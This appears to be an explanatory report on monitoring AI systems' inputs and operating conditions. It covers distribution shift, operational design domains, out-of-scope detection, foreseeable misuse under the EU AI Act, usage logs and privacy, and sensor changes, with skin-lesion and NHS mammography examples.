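# Monitoring the Inputs and Operating Environment of AI Systems: Unexpected Use, Sensor Changes and Environmental Conditions

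## How a system's inputs come to differ from its test data

Input monitoring means checking whether the data that an AI system receives in use still resemble the data on which its developers trained and tested it. Most current AI systems use machine learning, in which a training algorithm adjusts a model's internal parameters until its outputs fit a large set of examples. Developers then measure how often the model answers correctly on examples they held back from training. This measurement is a guide to later performance only if later inputs resemble the held-back examples. If they do not, there is an input-data mismatch, which assessors (developers, deployers, auditors, certifiers or regulators) must find.

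### The route of a photograph

To use a classifier of skin-lesion photographs, for example, someone might photograph a mole with a phone, answer a few questions about age and medical history, and submit everything through an app. The phone's software adjusts the photograph's colour and sharpness and compresses the file. The app crops and resizes the picture, and the model converts the resulting pixel values into a score for each possible diagnosis. The model that Rikhye, Loh and colleagues tested in *Closing the AI generalisation gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences* (2025) takes up to six photographs and 25 structured answers per case and assigns probabilities to 419 skin conditions.

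Users choose the lesion, the distance, the angle and what they use the app for, so they can send a photograph of a fungal nail or a dog's flank. Their photographs are often good. *Assessment of Quality and Utility of Patient-Taken Smartphone Photographs of Atopic Dermatitis*, a survey of 100 patients with eczema, rated 60 of 71 photographs as good and only 6 as bad. But more than half of the people who took them did so solely to show a physician, so they had a reason to take care. The answers users type are also input. Dolphin and Knowles (2026), in *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images*, tested three general models that accept both pictures and text, and two did worse when the input included structured details about the patient.

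Inputs also vary with the capture equipment. Phones differ in sensor design, colour processing and compression, as *Artificial Intelligence Meets Nail Diagnostics* notes, and a software update can alter the processing without visibly changing the phone. In *Artificial Intelligence Based Skin Analysis Models for Predicting Visual Grades*, models that grade facial skin gave the exact grade for forehead pigmentation on 58.7% of images from a DSLR (a professional-style camera), 55.2% of tablet images and 50.5% of phone images.

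The surroundings include the light in the room and whatever lies behind the arm. Rikhye and colleagues found that the model made more errors on images with large areas of clothing or background. The surroundings also include less visible things: the clinic, the season, the diseases going round and the other software the picture passes through. Their effect can be hard to separate from that of the camera. In the Korean facial-skin dataset behind *Region-Specific Calibration Achieves Excellent Inter-Device Reliability for Smartphone Dermatology* (2025), the DSLR pictures were taken in a measurement room with its own lighting equipment, and the phone and tablet pictures in a waiting room under ordinary ceiling lights, so differences between the two sets could come from the room as well as the camera.

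*Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019), a survey of methods for showing that machine-learning components are safe, divides the causes a little differently. It lists unrepresentative training data or use in a wider domain than planned, failures in the subsystems that feed the model, manipulation by an adversary, and changes in the process behind the data. It describes changes as especially pernicious when they arise because people react to the model itself, as when users learn which kind of picture gets a reassuring answer. The list fits the scheme of user, equipment and surroundings, except that training data can be unrepresentative before anything has changed.

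### Covariate, label and concept shift

Statisticians sort mismatches by what changes in the data, whatever the cause. Let x stand for an input (the photograph and the typed answers) and y for the correct diagnosis. The joint distribution P(x, y) gives the probability that a case combines that input with that diagnosis. There are two ways to factorise it:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x) = P(y) · P(x | y)

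P(y | x) is the probability of the diagnosis given the input, and P(x | y) is the probability of the input given the diagnosis. In covariate shift, P(x) changes while P(y | x) stays the same. In label shift, P(y) changes while P(x | y) stays the same. In concept shift, P(y | x) changes.

The table below illustrates the difference with invented counts. Suppose that a photograph shows only whether a mole's border is regular or irregular, and that the model classifies every mole with an irregular border as malignant and every mole with a regular border as benign. Each row describes 1,000 photographs.

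| Data | Irregular, malignant | Irregular, benign | Regular, malignant | Regular, benign | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test data | 90 | 90 | 10 | 810 | 90% |
| Covariate shift | 295 | 295 | 5 | 405 | 70% |
| Label shift | 270 | 70 | 30 | 630 | 90% |
| Concept shift | 45 | 135 | 10 | 810 | 85.5% |

The covariate shift might follow a campaign that urges people to send in pictures of moles with ragged edges. Irregular moles rise from 180 to 590 in every thousand cases, but half of them are still malignant, and the risk for regular moles is also unchanged. Accuracy still falls by 20 percentage points because the model is wrong about half of the irregular moles, and it now sees far more of them.

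The label shift might occur when a specialist clinic adopts the app. Malignant cases triple from 100 to 300, the same total as in the covariate row, but the individual cells differ. Nine in ten malignant moles still have an irregular border, as does one in ten benign ones. Accuracy stays at 90% because the model's error rate is the same for both diagnoses. But a positive answer, which the model gives for an irregular mole, is now correct in 79% of cases (270 of 340), up from 50%. A model that still assigned such moles a 50% risk would greatly understate the danger.

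A concept shift would occur if pathologists adopted a narrower definition of malignancy that reclassified half of the malignant moles with irregular borders as benign. The moles would look the same as before, with 180 in a thousand still having irregular borders.

Changes in users, equipment and surroundings do not correspond one to one with these types. A different group of users may bring different-looking moles, more disease or both. Acquisition shift, a change caused by the capturing equipment, its settings or its software, usually begins as covariate shift. But if a new camera blurs the picture so much that ragged borders look smooth, a smooth border no longer indicates the low risk it once did, and P(y | x) has changed too.

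Rikhye and colleagues, a team from Google and Stanford, found that label shift accounted for much of their model's drop in accuracy on new clinic cases. On held-back cases from its development sources, the model placed the correct diagnosis among its top three answers 82.6% of the time. On cases from 22 clinics in the San Francisco Bay Area, it did so 73.6% of the time with clinicians' photographs and 70.7% with patients' photographs. The difference between the two groups was within chance, so it is not good evidence that patients' photography lowered accuracy. Skin infections were more common in the clinics than in the development data, and inflammatory conditions were less common. When the team resampled the clinic cases to match the mix of diseases in the development data, accuracy rose to 83.6% for clinicians' photographs and 79.1% for patients' photographs.

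That looks like a complete explanation for the clinicians' photographs. But in the opposite calculation, development cases resampled to the clinics' mix scored 78.9%, still about five points above the clinicians' 73.6%. The matching in that direction used eleven broad categories of condition, so it may have missed differences among rarer diseases within each category. The study provides little evidence about individual phones, because the team had camera information for only about a tenth of the images. It is also limited to a model that had already been trained on varied sources. Bezerra, Thyago and colleagues (2025), in *DermAI*, found that models trained on public datasets failed on skin photographs collected locally with a phone app, and that further training on the local photographs helped.

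### What a test result covers

A test samples cases and counts correct answers. What it estimates is a weighted sum, in which f(x) is the model's answer and the square bracket equals 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

accuracy = Σ P(x, y) · [f(x) = y]

The model determines the bracketed terms in the sum, but their weights, P(x, y), depend on the world. If those weights change, the sum can change even though the model hasn't. With 900 correct answers in 1,000, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 88% to 92%. That interval accounts for sampling variation within one distribution, and the 70% in the covariate row lies far outside it.

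Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms (2023), in *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing*, used this point to criticise the draft EU AI Act of the time. The draft relied on the system's intended purpose, meaning the use, users and conditions the provider specifies, and on test data that were "sufficiently representative". In their view, a tester cannot work out from either phrase which cases to collect. They imagine a knife for cutting vegetables, developed on some apples, broccoli and ripe watermelons. It fails on one variety of apple and on some unripe melons, and it fails most of the time outside the kitchen, although its intended purpose has not changed. They would rather ask how probable it is that the knife fails while someone prepares a meal in a private household in Europe. That probability would probably be different for a commercial kitchen or a household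 in China.

Their remedy is to describe the application domain as a procedure for drawing random samples. No formula can describe every photograph that people might send, but a written procedure can explain how to gather cases one at a time so that, in principle, they cover the whole domain. It has to specify the sensors, such as the resolution of a camera or the model of an X-ray machine, the instructions for positioning patients, and a range or distribution for regional and environmental conditions. Engineers who know the field but took no part in development should all interpret the procedure the same way.

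In such a procedure for the skin classifier, a team might randomly pick a day of the year, then one of the general practices in Austria that use the app, then one adult among that day's patients with a pigmented mole. The patient would photograph the mole with their own phone, provided the camera has at least 12 megapixels, from 10 to 20 centimetres away in the ordinary light of the room. The team would then send the mole for biopsy. A second team could repeat this to get a comparable sample, and could tell that a picture from a dermatoscope (a magnifying skin camera) falls outside it, but could do neither with a description such as "helps people to check their moles".

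Nessler and colleagues add minimum performance levels, which developers should derive from the risks of the application, and a test on independent samples drawn after training. They reject fixed test sets for certification because knowledge of the samples eventually leaks into development. Even an ordinary random split of the data can cause leakage. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, trained a model to find runways in images taken during landing. They had to split their data by runway because pictures of the same runway are so alike that a random split would have put near-copies in both the training and test sets. Several photographs of the same mole would cause the same problem.

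Nessler and colleagues accept that this requires many labelled cases. One of them works for TÜV Austria, a certification company that could benefit from the compulsory testing they call for, but the statistical point still holds. They consider the method less applicable to chatbots, where they would test responses to typical first prompts because users can take the conversation anywhere after that.

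Time is a harder limit to overcome, because the procedure can draw only on cases that exist when the test takes place. A phone that goes on sale next spring may meet the twelve-megapixel condition and still process colour in a way that the test images don't reflect. Even a model that passes a perfect test therefore needs monitoring afterwards. Nessler and colleagues call differences between the data for learning and the data in use an unsolved problem for certification.

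### Operational design domain, training distribution and model scope

Monitoring a system's operating conditions requires stated limits to check them against. Engineers of automated vehicles call these limits the operational design domain (ODD), meaning the operating conditions under which a driving system, or one of its features, is specifically designed to function. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) takes this definition from the industry standard SAE J3016. The conditions can include surroundings, geography, time of day, and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road characteristics. For example, an automated motorway driving feature might have an ODD of dry, divided roads in daylight.

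Aviation has borrowed the term operational design domain (ODD) and defines it more strictly. In its concept paper on machine-learning applications, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) defines an operational domain for the whole AI-based system and an ODD for the component that contains the model. The ODD is a set of parameters, each with the range and distribution within which the component should operate. The permitted range of one parameter may depend on the value of another. Developers can add parameters for the sensors, such as a camera's brightness and contrast or the blur caused by vibration.

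The word "distribution" matters in EASA's version because inputs can change while staying within their permitted ranges. Suppose that the skin classifier's ODD admits patients from 18 to 90. If an app built for students becomes popular in retirement homes, every patient still falls within that range, so the change would show up only in a check against a stated distribution of ages. Such a distribution is difficult to specify, however. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), from the German Aerospace Center, observes that developers have no further guidance on how to define these domains, and proposes a tabular language for doing so. EASA is still developing its rules. It published its first formal proposal on AI trustworthiness, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025 and planned a second for 2026, according to *EASA publishes its first regulatory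 proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (Aviación al Día, 2025).

An ODD describes the conditions a system is designed for, and the training data may not match it. The training distribution is the distribution the training examples actually came from. An input unlike those drawn from it is out-of-distribution (OOD). Dario and colleagues checked a public set of 12,212 synthetic landing images against their own ODD, which they simplified for this check to permitted ranges for the aircraft's position and attitude. Only 7,868 of the images, about 64%, fell within those ranges. They discarded the rest before training, but a team that skipped the check would have trained on many approaches the system was not meant to handle.

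The third domain belongs to the individual model. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, define the model scope as the set of inputs on which the model is correct:

D_f = { x : f(x) = Ω(x) }

Here Ω(x) is the correct answer for input x. For tasks without a simple right or wrong answer, "correct" means "acceptably accurate". Two models trained on the same data will probably have different scopes, and retraining a model changes its scope. Nobody can map a model's full scope, because that would require knowing the correct answer to every possible input.

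The training distribution is an unreliable stand-in for a model's scope, the set of inputs it handles correctly. Guérin and colleagues tested an image classifier on pictures they gradually brightened. Its accuracy was 93.7% on the original pictures and 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9% at brightness factors of two, three and four. There is no obvious point at which the pictures become out-of-distribution (OOD). If an assessor counts the pictures at factor two as OOD, a monitor that rejects them will discard about four correct answers for every wrong one. The classifier also got roughly 6% of the original pictures wrong, although these were not OOD.

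An input to the skin classifier can be inside one of these boundaries and outside another. A mole under a tattoo may be outside the training distribution but inside an ODD that has no condition about tattoos, and it is also inside the model scope if the model happens to classify it correctly. An ordinary-looking mole of a kind common in the training data may be inside both the ODD and the training distribution but outside the model scope, because the model classified it as benign and a biopsy shows melanoma. A child's mole is outside an adults-only ODD even if the training data included children and the model's answer is correct.

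Guérin and colleagues use "out-of-model-scope" to mean a model error, but *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) applies the term to inputs for which the model's internal representation lacks the features its prediction normally relies on. The absence of those features is a possible sign of error.

### Why assessors watch inputs

Stating a system's intended domain does not stop people from using it outside that domain. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) says that ensuring a component is used only within its target scope is commonly hard, or even impossible, and therefore turns to detecting out-of-scope use during operation. How much assessors can detect depends on their access to the system. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI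 Systems in the Wild*, describe the usual levels of access. A developer's own staff can inspect the model and its training data. Outside auditors typically get partial access, and regulators get partial or full access. Independent researchers and ordinary users can only submit inputs and look at the outputs.

Comparing the skin classifier's answers with the correct diagnoses would show directly whether it still works, but Vadlamani and colleagues point out that after deployment correct answers may come late or not at all. A biopsy takes time, and doctors order one mainly for moles that already look suspicious. Someone the app reassures may never see a doctor, so missed cancers are the errors least likely to be labeled. Expert opinion is also slow and does not always settle the diagnosis. Rikhye and colleagues had three dermatologists assess each case independently, and all three agreed on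 fewer than half of the cases with patients' photographs.

The inputs, by contrast, are available as soon as someone presses "send", and checking them requires no diagnosis. Checking them can reveal the large rise in irregular moles in the table's covariate row and the smaller rise in the label row, but not the change in the concept row, where the photographs are the same as before. Ashmore and colleagues list monitoring a model's inputs and monitoring its operating environment as separate activities, and this is one reason to do both. An assessor could learn from the new guideline that pathologists had changed their definition of malignancy, but could not learn it from the app's photographs.

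## Use outside the intended purpose and unexpected user input

Mismatches caused by users are hard to specify in advance, because users choose both what to send and what to do with the answer. Someone can send the skin classifier a photograph of a carpet, use an app intended only for adults on a child, or submit an ordinary picture for a purpose the developers never considered. A check on the picture can catch the carpet fairly easily, but it may reveal nothing about the purpose.

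### Wrong input, wrong population, wrong task, manipulation

A photograph that shows no skin, such as one of a carpet, is the wrong kind of input for a model that classifies skin conditions, and the error is visible in the picture itself. None of the 419 conditions in the model that Rikhye and colleagues tested fits a carpet, but a classifier that must divide its probabilities among a fixed list of conditions will still rank some above others.

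Use on the wrong population may not be detectable from the image. A close-up of a seven-year-old's mole can look much like an adult's, so an app intended for adults depends on the age that the user types in. A parent who enters their own age unintentionally bypasses that check.

Use for the wrong task is even harder to detect. Tan, Taeihagh and Baxter (2022), in *The Risks of Machine Learning Systems*, call this "misapplication risk" and define it as the risk that even an ideal system poses when people use it in a way its creators did not intend. Greater accuracy therefore doesn't remove it. Their example is a driver who treats a semi-autonomous car as fully autonomous and takes both hands off the wheel. An insurer might run applicants' photographs through the skin classifier to set premiums. Every photograph could show an adult's mole in good light and every diagnosis could be correct, so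 the only sign of misuse might be that one account submitted photographs of several hundred people's moles.

In deliberate manipulation, someone chooses or alters an input to get a particular output. Users of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released in 2016, pushed it into posting offensive messages within a day. *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2022) generally treats malicious and accidental misuse together, partly because one safeguard, such as accepting only inputs that meet set criteria, can stop some attacks and some honest mistakes. But a detection rate measured on accidental misuse will probably overstate how well the detector catches deliberate misuse, because a manipulator, unlike someone making an honest mistake, has a reason to make the input look ordinary.

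### Intended purpose and foreseeable misuse in EU law

An assessor needs a description of a system's expected uses to judge whether a use is unexpected. Under the EU's AI Act, the provider, which is the organisation that puts the system on the market under its own name, supplies that description. *Article 3* in the European Commission's online edition of the Act defines "intended purpose" as the use the provider intends, including the "specific context and conditions of use", as set out in the instructions for use, promotional and sales materials and statements, and technical documentation. "Reasonably foreseeable misuse" is use that departs from this purpose but could reasonably be foreseen from how people behave or how the system interacts with other software, including AI. The EU amended the Act in 2026 but did not change either definition, as the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Subject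 matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* shows.

The provider's own materials thus define the intended purpose, but the limits of foreseeable misuse depend on how people behave. *Recital 65* refers to uses that may reasonably be expected from "readily predictable human behaviour", given the characteristics of the particular system. If an app is meant for adults' moles, it is surely predictable that a parent will photograph a child's mole or that someone will photograph a rash. It probably isn't predictable that a zoologist will use the app to sort frogs. Monitoring can change what counts as foreseeable. Once a provider's logs show hundreds of photographs of rashes each week, the provider can hardly argue that nobody could have foreseen them.

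Providers of high-risk systems must manage the risks of foreseeable misuse as well as those of intended use. A diagnostic app is high-risk if product-safety law classes it as a device that needs third-party assessment. Under the recital, the provider must describe in the instructions any known or foreseeable misuse that may create risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. The provider does not have to train the model further to address such misuse, although the recital encourages providers to consider doing so.

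The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat high-risk uses as part of a system's intended purpose if the provider presents the system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude those uses, particularly where they are feasible and foreseeable. Under the draft, excluding a use in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes it. An assessor must therefore read the advertising as well as the manual to determine the intended purpose. The Commission published the draft for comment on 19 May 2026, and even the final version will not bind the courts.

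A customer can also change a system's purpose. The CEE Legal Matters article *How AI's intended purpose could define companies' EU regulatory burden* imagines that Microsoft forbids using its general assistant Copilot to filter job applications, but someone in a company uses it to screen CVs anyway. Anyone who changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes it high-risk takes on the legal obligations of a provider. A lawyer quoted in the article calls these provisions a "massive time bomb", because a company might become a provider without noticing. The EU has since postponed the obligations for high-risk uses such as recruitment from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Such use is still hard to detect from the inputs, because a CV is an ordinary document for an office assistant to summarise and only the employer knows how the summary is used.

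### Format and range checks

Monitoring starts with rules that need no machine learning. The skin app can check that the file is a readable image of sufficient resolution, that there are no more than six photographs, and that the age entered is between 18 and 90. Such rules take little work to build and run, and anyone can see why they rejected an input. They can also compare fields, for instance to flag a body site that contradicts an earlier answer. But they can't detect whether a photograph shows skin, so a sharp, well-lit photograph of a dog would pass them all.

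Checks on picture quality are less clear-cut and can burden patients, as happened with Google's system for detecting diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes. The system assessed photographs that nurses took of the back of the eye. Beede and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*, observed its use and interviewed staff at 11 clinics in Thailand. Of the 1,838 images the system processed in its first six months, 21% did not meet its standard for grading. Most of the clinics had no dedicated room that staff could darken, which made good pictures harder to take. Patients whose images failed faced a referral to a specialist, sometimes when the nurse could see no sign of disease in the rejected picture.

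These images showed the intended organ, came from the intended patients and were submitted for the intended task. The check improved safety by keeping the model from grading poor images, but it also caused extra journeys for patients and extra work for nurses. The 21% is an upper bound on the share of all images that the check rejected unnecessarily, because the model might have graded some of the rejected images incorrectly.

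### Detectors of out-of-scope requests

The next step is a detector that checks the content of each input. For the skin app, this could be a second, smaller classifier that separates photographs of human skin from everything else. For a customer-service assistant, the detector has to separate requests the assistant can handle from those it can't. One common design scores a request against each supported type and rejects it if the highest score falls below a threshold. Other designs score how statistically unusual an input is.

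Larson, Mahendran and colleagues built a widely used benchmark for this task in *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (2019). It contains 22,500 queries of 150 supported types, such as asking for a bank balance, and 1,200 queries that fit none of them. With a confidence threshold, BERT, a language model from 2018, identified the right type for about 96% of the supported queries but recognised only about half of the out-of-scope ones. Language models have improved greatly since then, so these figures don't indicate how well a current detector would perform. A developer should still report the two rates separately. Supported queries far outnumber the others in this benchmark, so an average over all the queries would have hidden BERT's weakness.

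Even a much better detector can produce mostly false alarms when out-of-scope requests are rare. Suppose that 0.5% of 100,000 requests are out of scope, and that the detector catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It catches 450 of the 500 out-of-scope requests, but it also flags 1,990 of the 99,500 legitimate ones. Of its 2,440 alarms, 450 are correct, or 18%. The table varies the other assumptions and keeps the detection rate at 90%.

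| Requests out of scope | Legitimate requests wrongly flagged | Correct alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2% | 450 | 1,990 | 18% |
| 1% | 2% | 900 | 1,980 | 31% |
| 0.5% | 0.1% | 450 | about 100 | 82% |

Raising the detection rate from 90% to 100% would add only 50 correct alarms. Nearly all the possible improvement would come from lowering the false-alarm rate.

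Whether 18% is good enough depends on what follows an alarm. If the app asks "Does this photograph show your skin?", 1,990 people lose a few seconds, but the same detector is unacceptable if the app suspends their accounts. Reviewing every alarm at two minutes each would take one person about 81 hours.

The false alarms also blur trends. If out-of-scope requests doubled from 0.5% to 1%, the number of alarms would rise only from 2,440 to 2,880, an increase of 18%. An assessor who knows both error rates can correct for this:

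share out of scope = (alarm rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

In the original example this gives (0.0244 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02) = 0.005, the correct 0.5%. But the result is sensitive to small errors in the rates. If a new phone raised the false-alarm rate to 2.2% and the assessor kept using 2%, the formula would give 0.73%, and misuse would seem to have grown by almost half when it hadn't grown. The assessor therefore needs to re-measure the false-alarm rate from time to time by having people check a random sample of requests, including some that raised no alarm.

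### Usage logs, the documented purpose and complaints

A log can show patterns that a detector misses because it checks each request separately. An assessor might sample a month's requests to the skin app, sort them into moles, rashes, nails, animals and pictures without skin, and count the requests per account. The insurer with several hundred applicants would stand out in these counts, even though none of its photographs did individually. As Vadlamani and colleagues point out, large audits need software to select the records within scope, and the software's mistakes carry over into the audit. For example, an audit can't measure misuse if the software discards every request that looks like misuse.

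The assessor then compares the categories with the documented purpose. This is much easier if the documentation also covers other uses people might attempt. Barrett and colleagues advise developers to list both beneficial uses and possible misuses, and to revisit the lists at planned milestones or at least once a year. They suggest including marketing and sales staff to help identify beneficial uses, and security staff to help identify misuses. A category in the logs that appears on neither list is a use the developers did not anticipate, but it is not necessarily harmful. If people use the skin app to follow the healing of a surgical scar, the provider may decide to test and support that use, or to warn against it.

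An audit may cover a system only when people use it "within reason", and Vadlamani and colleagues note that this leaves the auditor to decide what is reasonable. That decision can determine the audit's result. For example, if the auditor of an app that assesses moles excludes its use on children as misuse, the app's errors on children disappear from its accuracy figures, even though a provider could easily have foreseen them.

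The necessary logs are often unavailable. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, collected practitioners' views at three workshops and reviewed 87 papers for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A model's developer may not know how people use it unless the company deploying it monitors use and passes the information on. Employers also cannot see how staff use AI services through personal accounts. Workshop participants also said that many organisations do not track violations of their own terms of service.

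Complaints can fill some of these gaps because they can come from people who never used the system, such as a job applicant who suspects that a chatbot rejected their CV. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency, in its *Statement 38*, requires government agencies to monitor for unintended consequences. It says this typically includes giving people ways to report problems or contest outcomes, and suggests that agencies consider anonymous channels. It also suggests checking whether some demographic groups are missing from the users. This check is useful because logs and user feedback contain nothing from people who don't use the system.

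The number of complaints is nevertheless a poor measure of misuse. One workshop participant told Rao and colleagues that people are likely to ignore automated surveys, or to answer only when they are unhappy. Some never report a problem because reporting is too much trouble or they don't know they can. Someone who misuses a system successfully has no reason to complain. Tan and colleagues expect that an organisation relying only on whistleblowers and journalists would miss the vast majority of misuse. A single detailed complaint may still reveal a use that no one had listed or built a detector for.

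### What "unexpected" can mean for a chatbot

All of these comparisons assume that the system's purpose is narrow enough for some uses to fall outside it. A general-purpose chatbot accepts questions about moles, tax, poetry and divorce, and its provider advertises that breadth. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published large studies of what people ask.

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes an Anthropic tool that identifies the topics of conversations without starting from a fixed list. A language model summarises each conversation, software groups similar summaries, and a model then names the groups and arranges them in a hierarchy. The model has instructions to leave out private details, and the tool discards groups that contain too few users or conversations. In a million conversations with the chatbot Claude, the largest category was web and mobile app development, at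 more than 10%. The tool also found smaller groups that few people would have listed beforehand, such as dream interpretation and crossword hints. In a test on nearly 20,000 artificial conversations whose topics the team knew, it reconstructed the distribution of topics with 94% accuracy.

*How People Use ChatGPT*, an OpenAI study by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), used language models to sort a sample of about a million conversations into categories defined in advance. Software removed personal details first, and no researcher read the messages. Practical guidance, information-seeking and writing made up nearly 80% of conversations. Programming accounted for 4.2% of messages, and relationships and personal reflection for 1.9%. The share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to more than 70% in about a year.

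The difference between 10% and 4.2% doesn't show that Claude's users program more than twice as often, because one study counted conversations and the other counted messages, and their categories differ. Tamkin and colleagues also caution that their results may not apply to systems with other users. The difference in method matters more for finding unexpected use. A fixed list of categories works well for tracking known topics from month to month, but a new kind of use ends up in "other" or in the nearest familiar category. Grouping can reveal a new use if enough people share it.

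"Unexpected" could still mean several things for a chatbot. It could mean rare, but rarity is a weak reason for concern at this scale. ChatGPT's users were sending about 18 billion messages a week by July 2025, and 1.9% of that is more than 300 million. It could mean against the provider's usage policy, which is a workable test for prohibited uses but doesn't help with the many uses the policy doesn't cover. It could also refer to the user. Participants in the NIST workshops wanted to know whether children, elderly people in care or doctors were using a system, because the stakes of the same answer can differ between these groups.

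For an assessor, the most useful meaning is probably "not covered by the tests". If a developer has evaluated a chatbot on programming and general knowledge, and the logs show that millions of people ask it about medication, the tests have missed a common use, even though these people are using the product as advertised. The assessor can compare the distribution of use with the distribution of test cases, as in the earlier example of the skin photographs, and the developer can close the gap by testing the new use. This approach also fits the Commission's draft guidelines, under which a provider that markets a system for everything can't easily treat a high-risk use as someone else's misuse.

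However, usage studies provide little information about users' purposes. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that their tool cannot definitively determine the intention behind a request. A nurse, a novelist and someone in danger may all ask about the lethal dose of a drug, and their questions would receive the same topic label.

### Monitoring use and protecting privacy

To find out how people use a system, a person or a program has to examine what they send, which can be very private. A photograph of a mole, for example, may show a tattoo or part of a face. Removing names is often not enough to protect privacy. Rao and colleagues cite research in which tools for detecting personal information missed most of the sensitive material in sexually explicit chats, and a warning that timestamps and activity details could help outsiders identify a user. Without consent, a company may also be legally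 unable to share logs that contain personal data. If people expect someone to read their questions, they may also stop asking the ones that matter most to them.

The usual way to protect privacy is to report only aggregates, as the Anthropic and OpenAI studies did. This works well for large trends, but Tamkin and colleagues describe a trade-off between privacy and granularity. A minimum group size protects the few people who share an unusual use, but it also hides that use from the assessor, even when it is dangerous. Aggregates also can't identify the account that a provider would need to suspend. Other monitoring tools keep the detailed records inside the developer's or deployer's organisation and rely on further safeguards there, which preserves the detail but requires users to trust the organisation.

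In the base-rate example, if staff open every flagged request, they read 1,990 legitimate requests to find 450 that are out of scope. They therefore see more than four innocent people's photographs for each correct alarm. Lowering the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would cut the number of legitimate requests they read to about 100. Because a more accurate detector protects privacy as well as saving labour, an assessor should ask for the detector's false-alarm rate before accepting a plan for human review.

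How much data an assessor needs to see also depends on the case. Format and range checks can run on the user's phone and discard what they reject. A detector of non-skin photographs can prompt the user for another picture and keep only a count. For a system with a narrow purpose, an assessor should be able to answer most questions about the wrong kind of input from such counts and a small random sample that people have agreed to share. The privacy objection is strongest for use on the wrong task and deliberate manipulation, because detecting them tends to require linking requests to an account over time. The Australian standard calls for monitoring of inputs for misuse, but it also requires agencies to ensure that only authorised users carry out human review and that those users can completely delete data given to the model. These requirements limit who sees the data and for how long. Detection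 rates cannot settle whether a given misuse is serious enough to justify linking people's requests, because that is a value judgement.

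## Changes in sensors and data-capture equipment

Changes in the equipment that captures data can alter a system's inputs even when the same people use the system for the same purpose. For example, a hospital may replace an X-ray machine, a phone maker may update its camera software, or dirt may build up on a lens. The images may look the same to the people who take and read them, while the model's scores shift enough to change its decisions.

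### From light to file

*Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (Baek, Park and colleagues, 2024) divides digital photography into four steps. Light from the scene enters the camera, the sensor converts it into an electrical signal, the camera's software processes the signal, and the camera produces the final image. Mammography follows similar steps, but the machine sends X-rays through the breast and a detector records what comes out the other side.

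Changes can occur at any of these steps. Dirt blocks or scatters light before it reaches the sensor, and an ageing sensor may respond differently to the same light. A new exposure setting changes how much light the sensor collects. A software update changes the processing but not the lens or sensor, and a replacement device can change every step at once. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), written for the US Air Force, lists both dirt on sensors and updates to sensor software as causes of shifts in the data. Dirt usually builds up slowly, so the data may not visibly change on any single day, whereas an update can take effect overnight.

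The step at which a change occurs also affects how much can be repaired. If too little light reaches the sensor to record the edge of a mole, later processing cannot restore the edge. If an update only sharpens the picture, the edge is still there, and the main problem may be that the model's scores have shifted relative to a fixed threshold.

People easily overlook such changes. A radiologist looking for a tumour can disregard a slight difference in contrast. But a model calculates its score from the pixel values, so small differences across many pixels can add up to a different score. The National Academies warn that even sensor noise too faint for people to see can cause a model to make errors.

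### Google's mammography system in the NHS

The UK's National Health Service (NHS) invites women for breast screening every three years, and two people normally read each mammogram. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested whether a Google system could replace the second reader. The system scores each case and recommends recalling the woman for further tests if the score exceeds a threshold, called the operating point. The team first ran it on past mammograms, mostly from 2015 and 2016, of 115,973 women from five screening services. It detected 54.1% of the cancers that were found within 39 months, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader. It would have recalled 6.5% of the women, compared with 5.5% for the first reader.

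The system's results were similar for machines from Hologic, Siemens and GE, but comparing only manufacturers would have missed a difference between two Hologic models. The system would have recalled 10.9% (95% confidence interval 10.0–11.8%) of the 4,692 women whose images came from the newer Selenia Dimensions, and 6.3% (6.1–6.4%) of the 77,840 whose images came from the older Lorad Selenia. The intervals are far apart, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

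In the winter of 2023–24, the team ran the system in the background on new mammograms at 12 sites of two London services, without affecting anyone's care. The team had set the initial operating points on data from 2016. After about two weeks, it reviewed the recall rates and then raised the thresholds. It used recall rates because it did not yet know enough about which women had cancer.

| Recall rate | Service 1, AI | Service 1, first reader | Service 2, AI | Service 2, first reader |
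|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial operating point | 11.3% | 3.8% | 12.3% | 5.3% |
| Adjusted operating point | 6.7% | 4.7% | 10% | 4.7% |

The team wanted the AI's recall rate to be no more than two percentage points above the first reader's. The adjustment achieved this at service 1, but at service 2 the gap was still 5.3 points.

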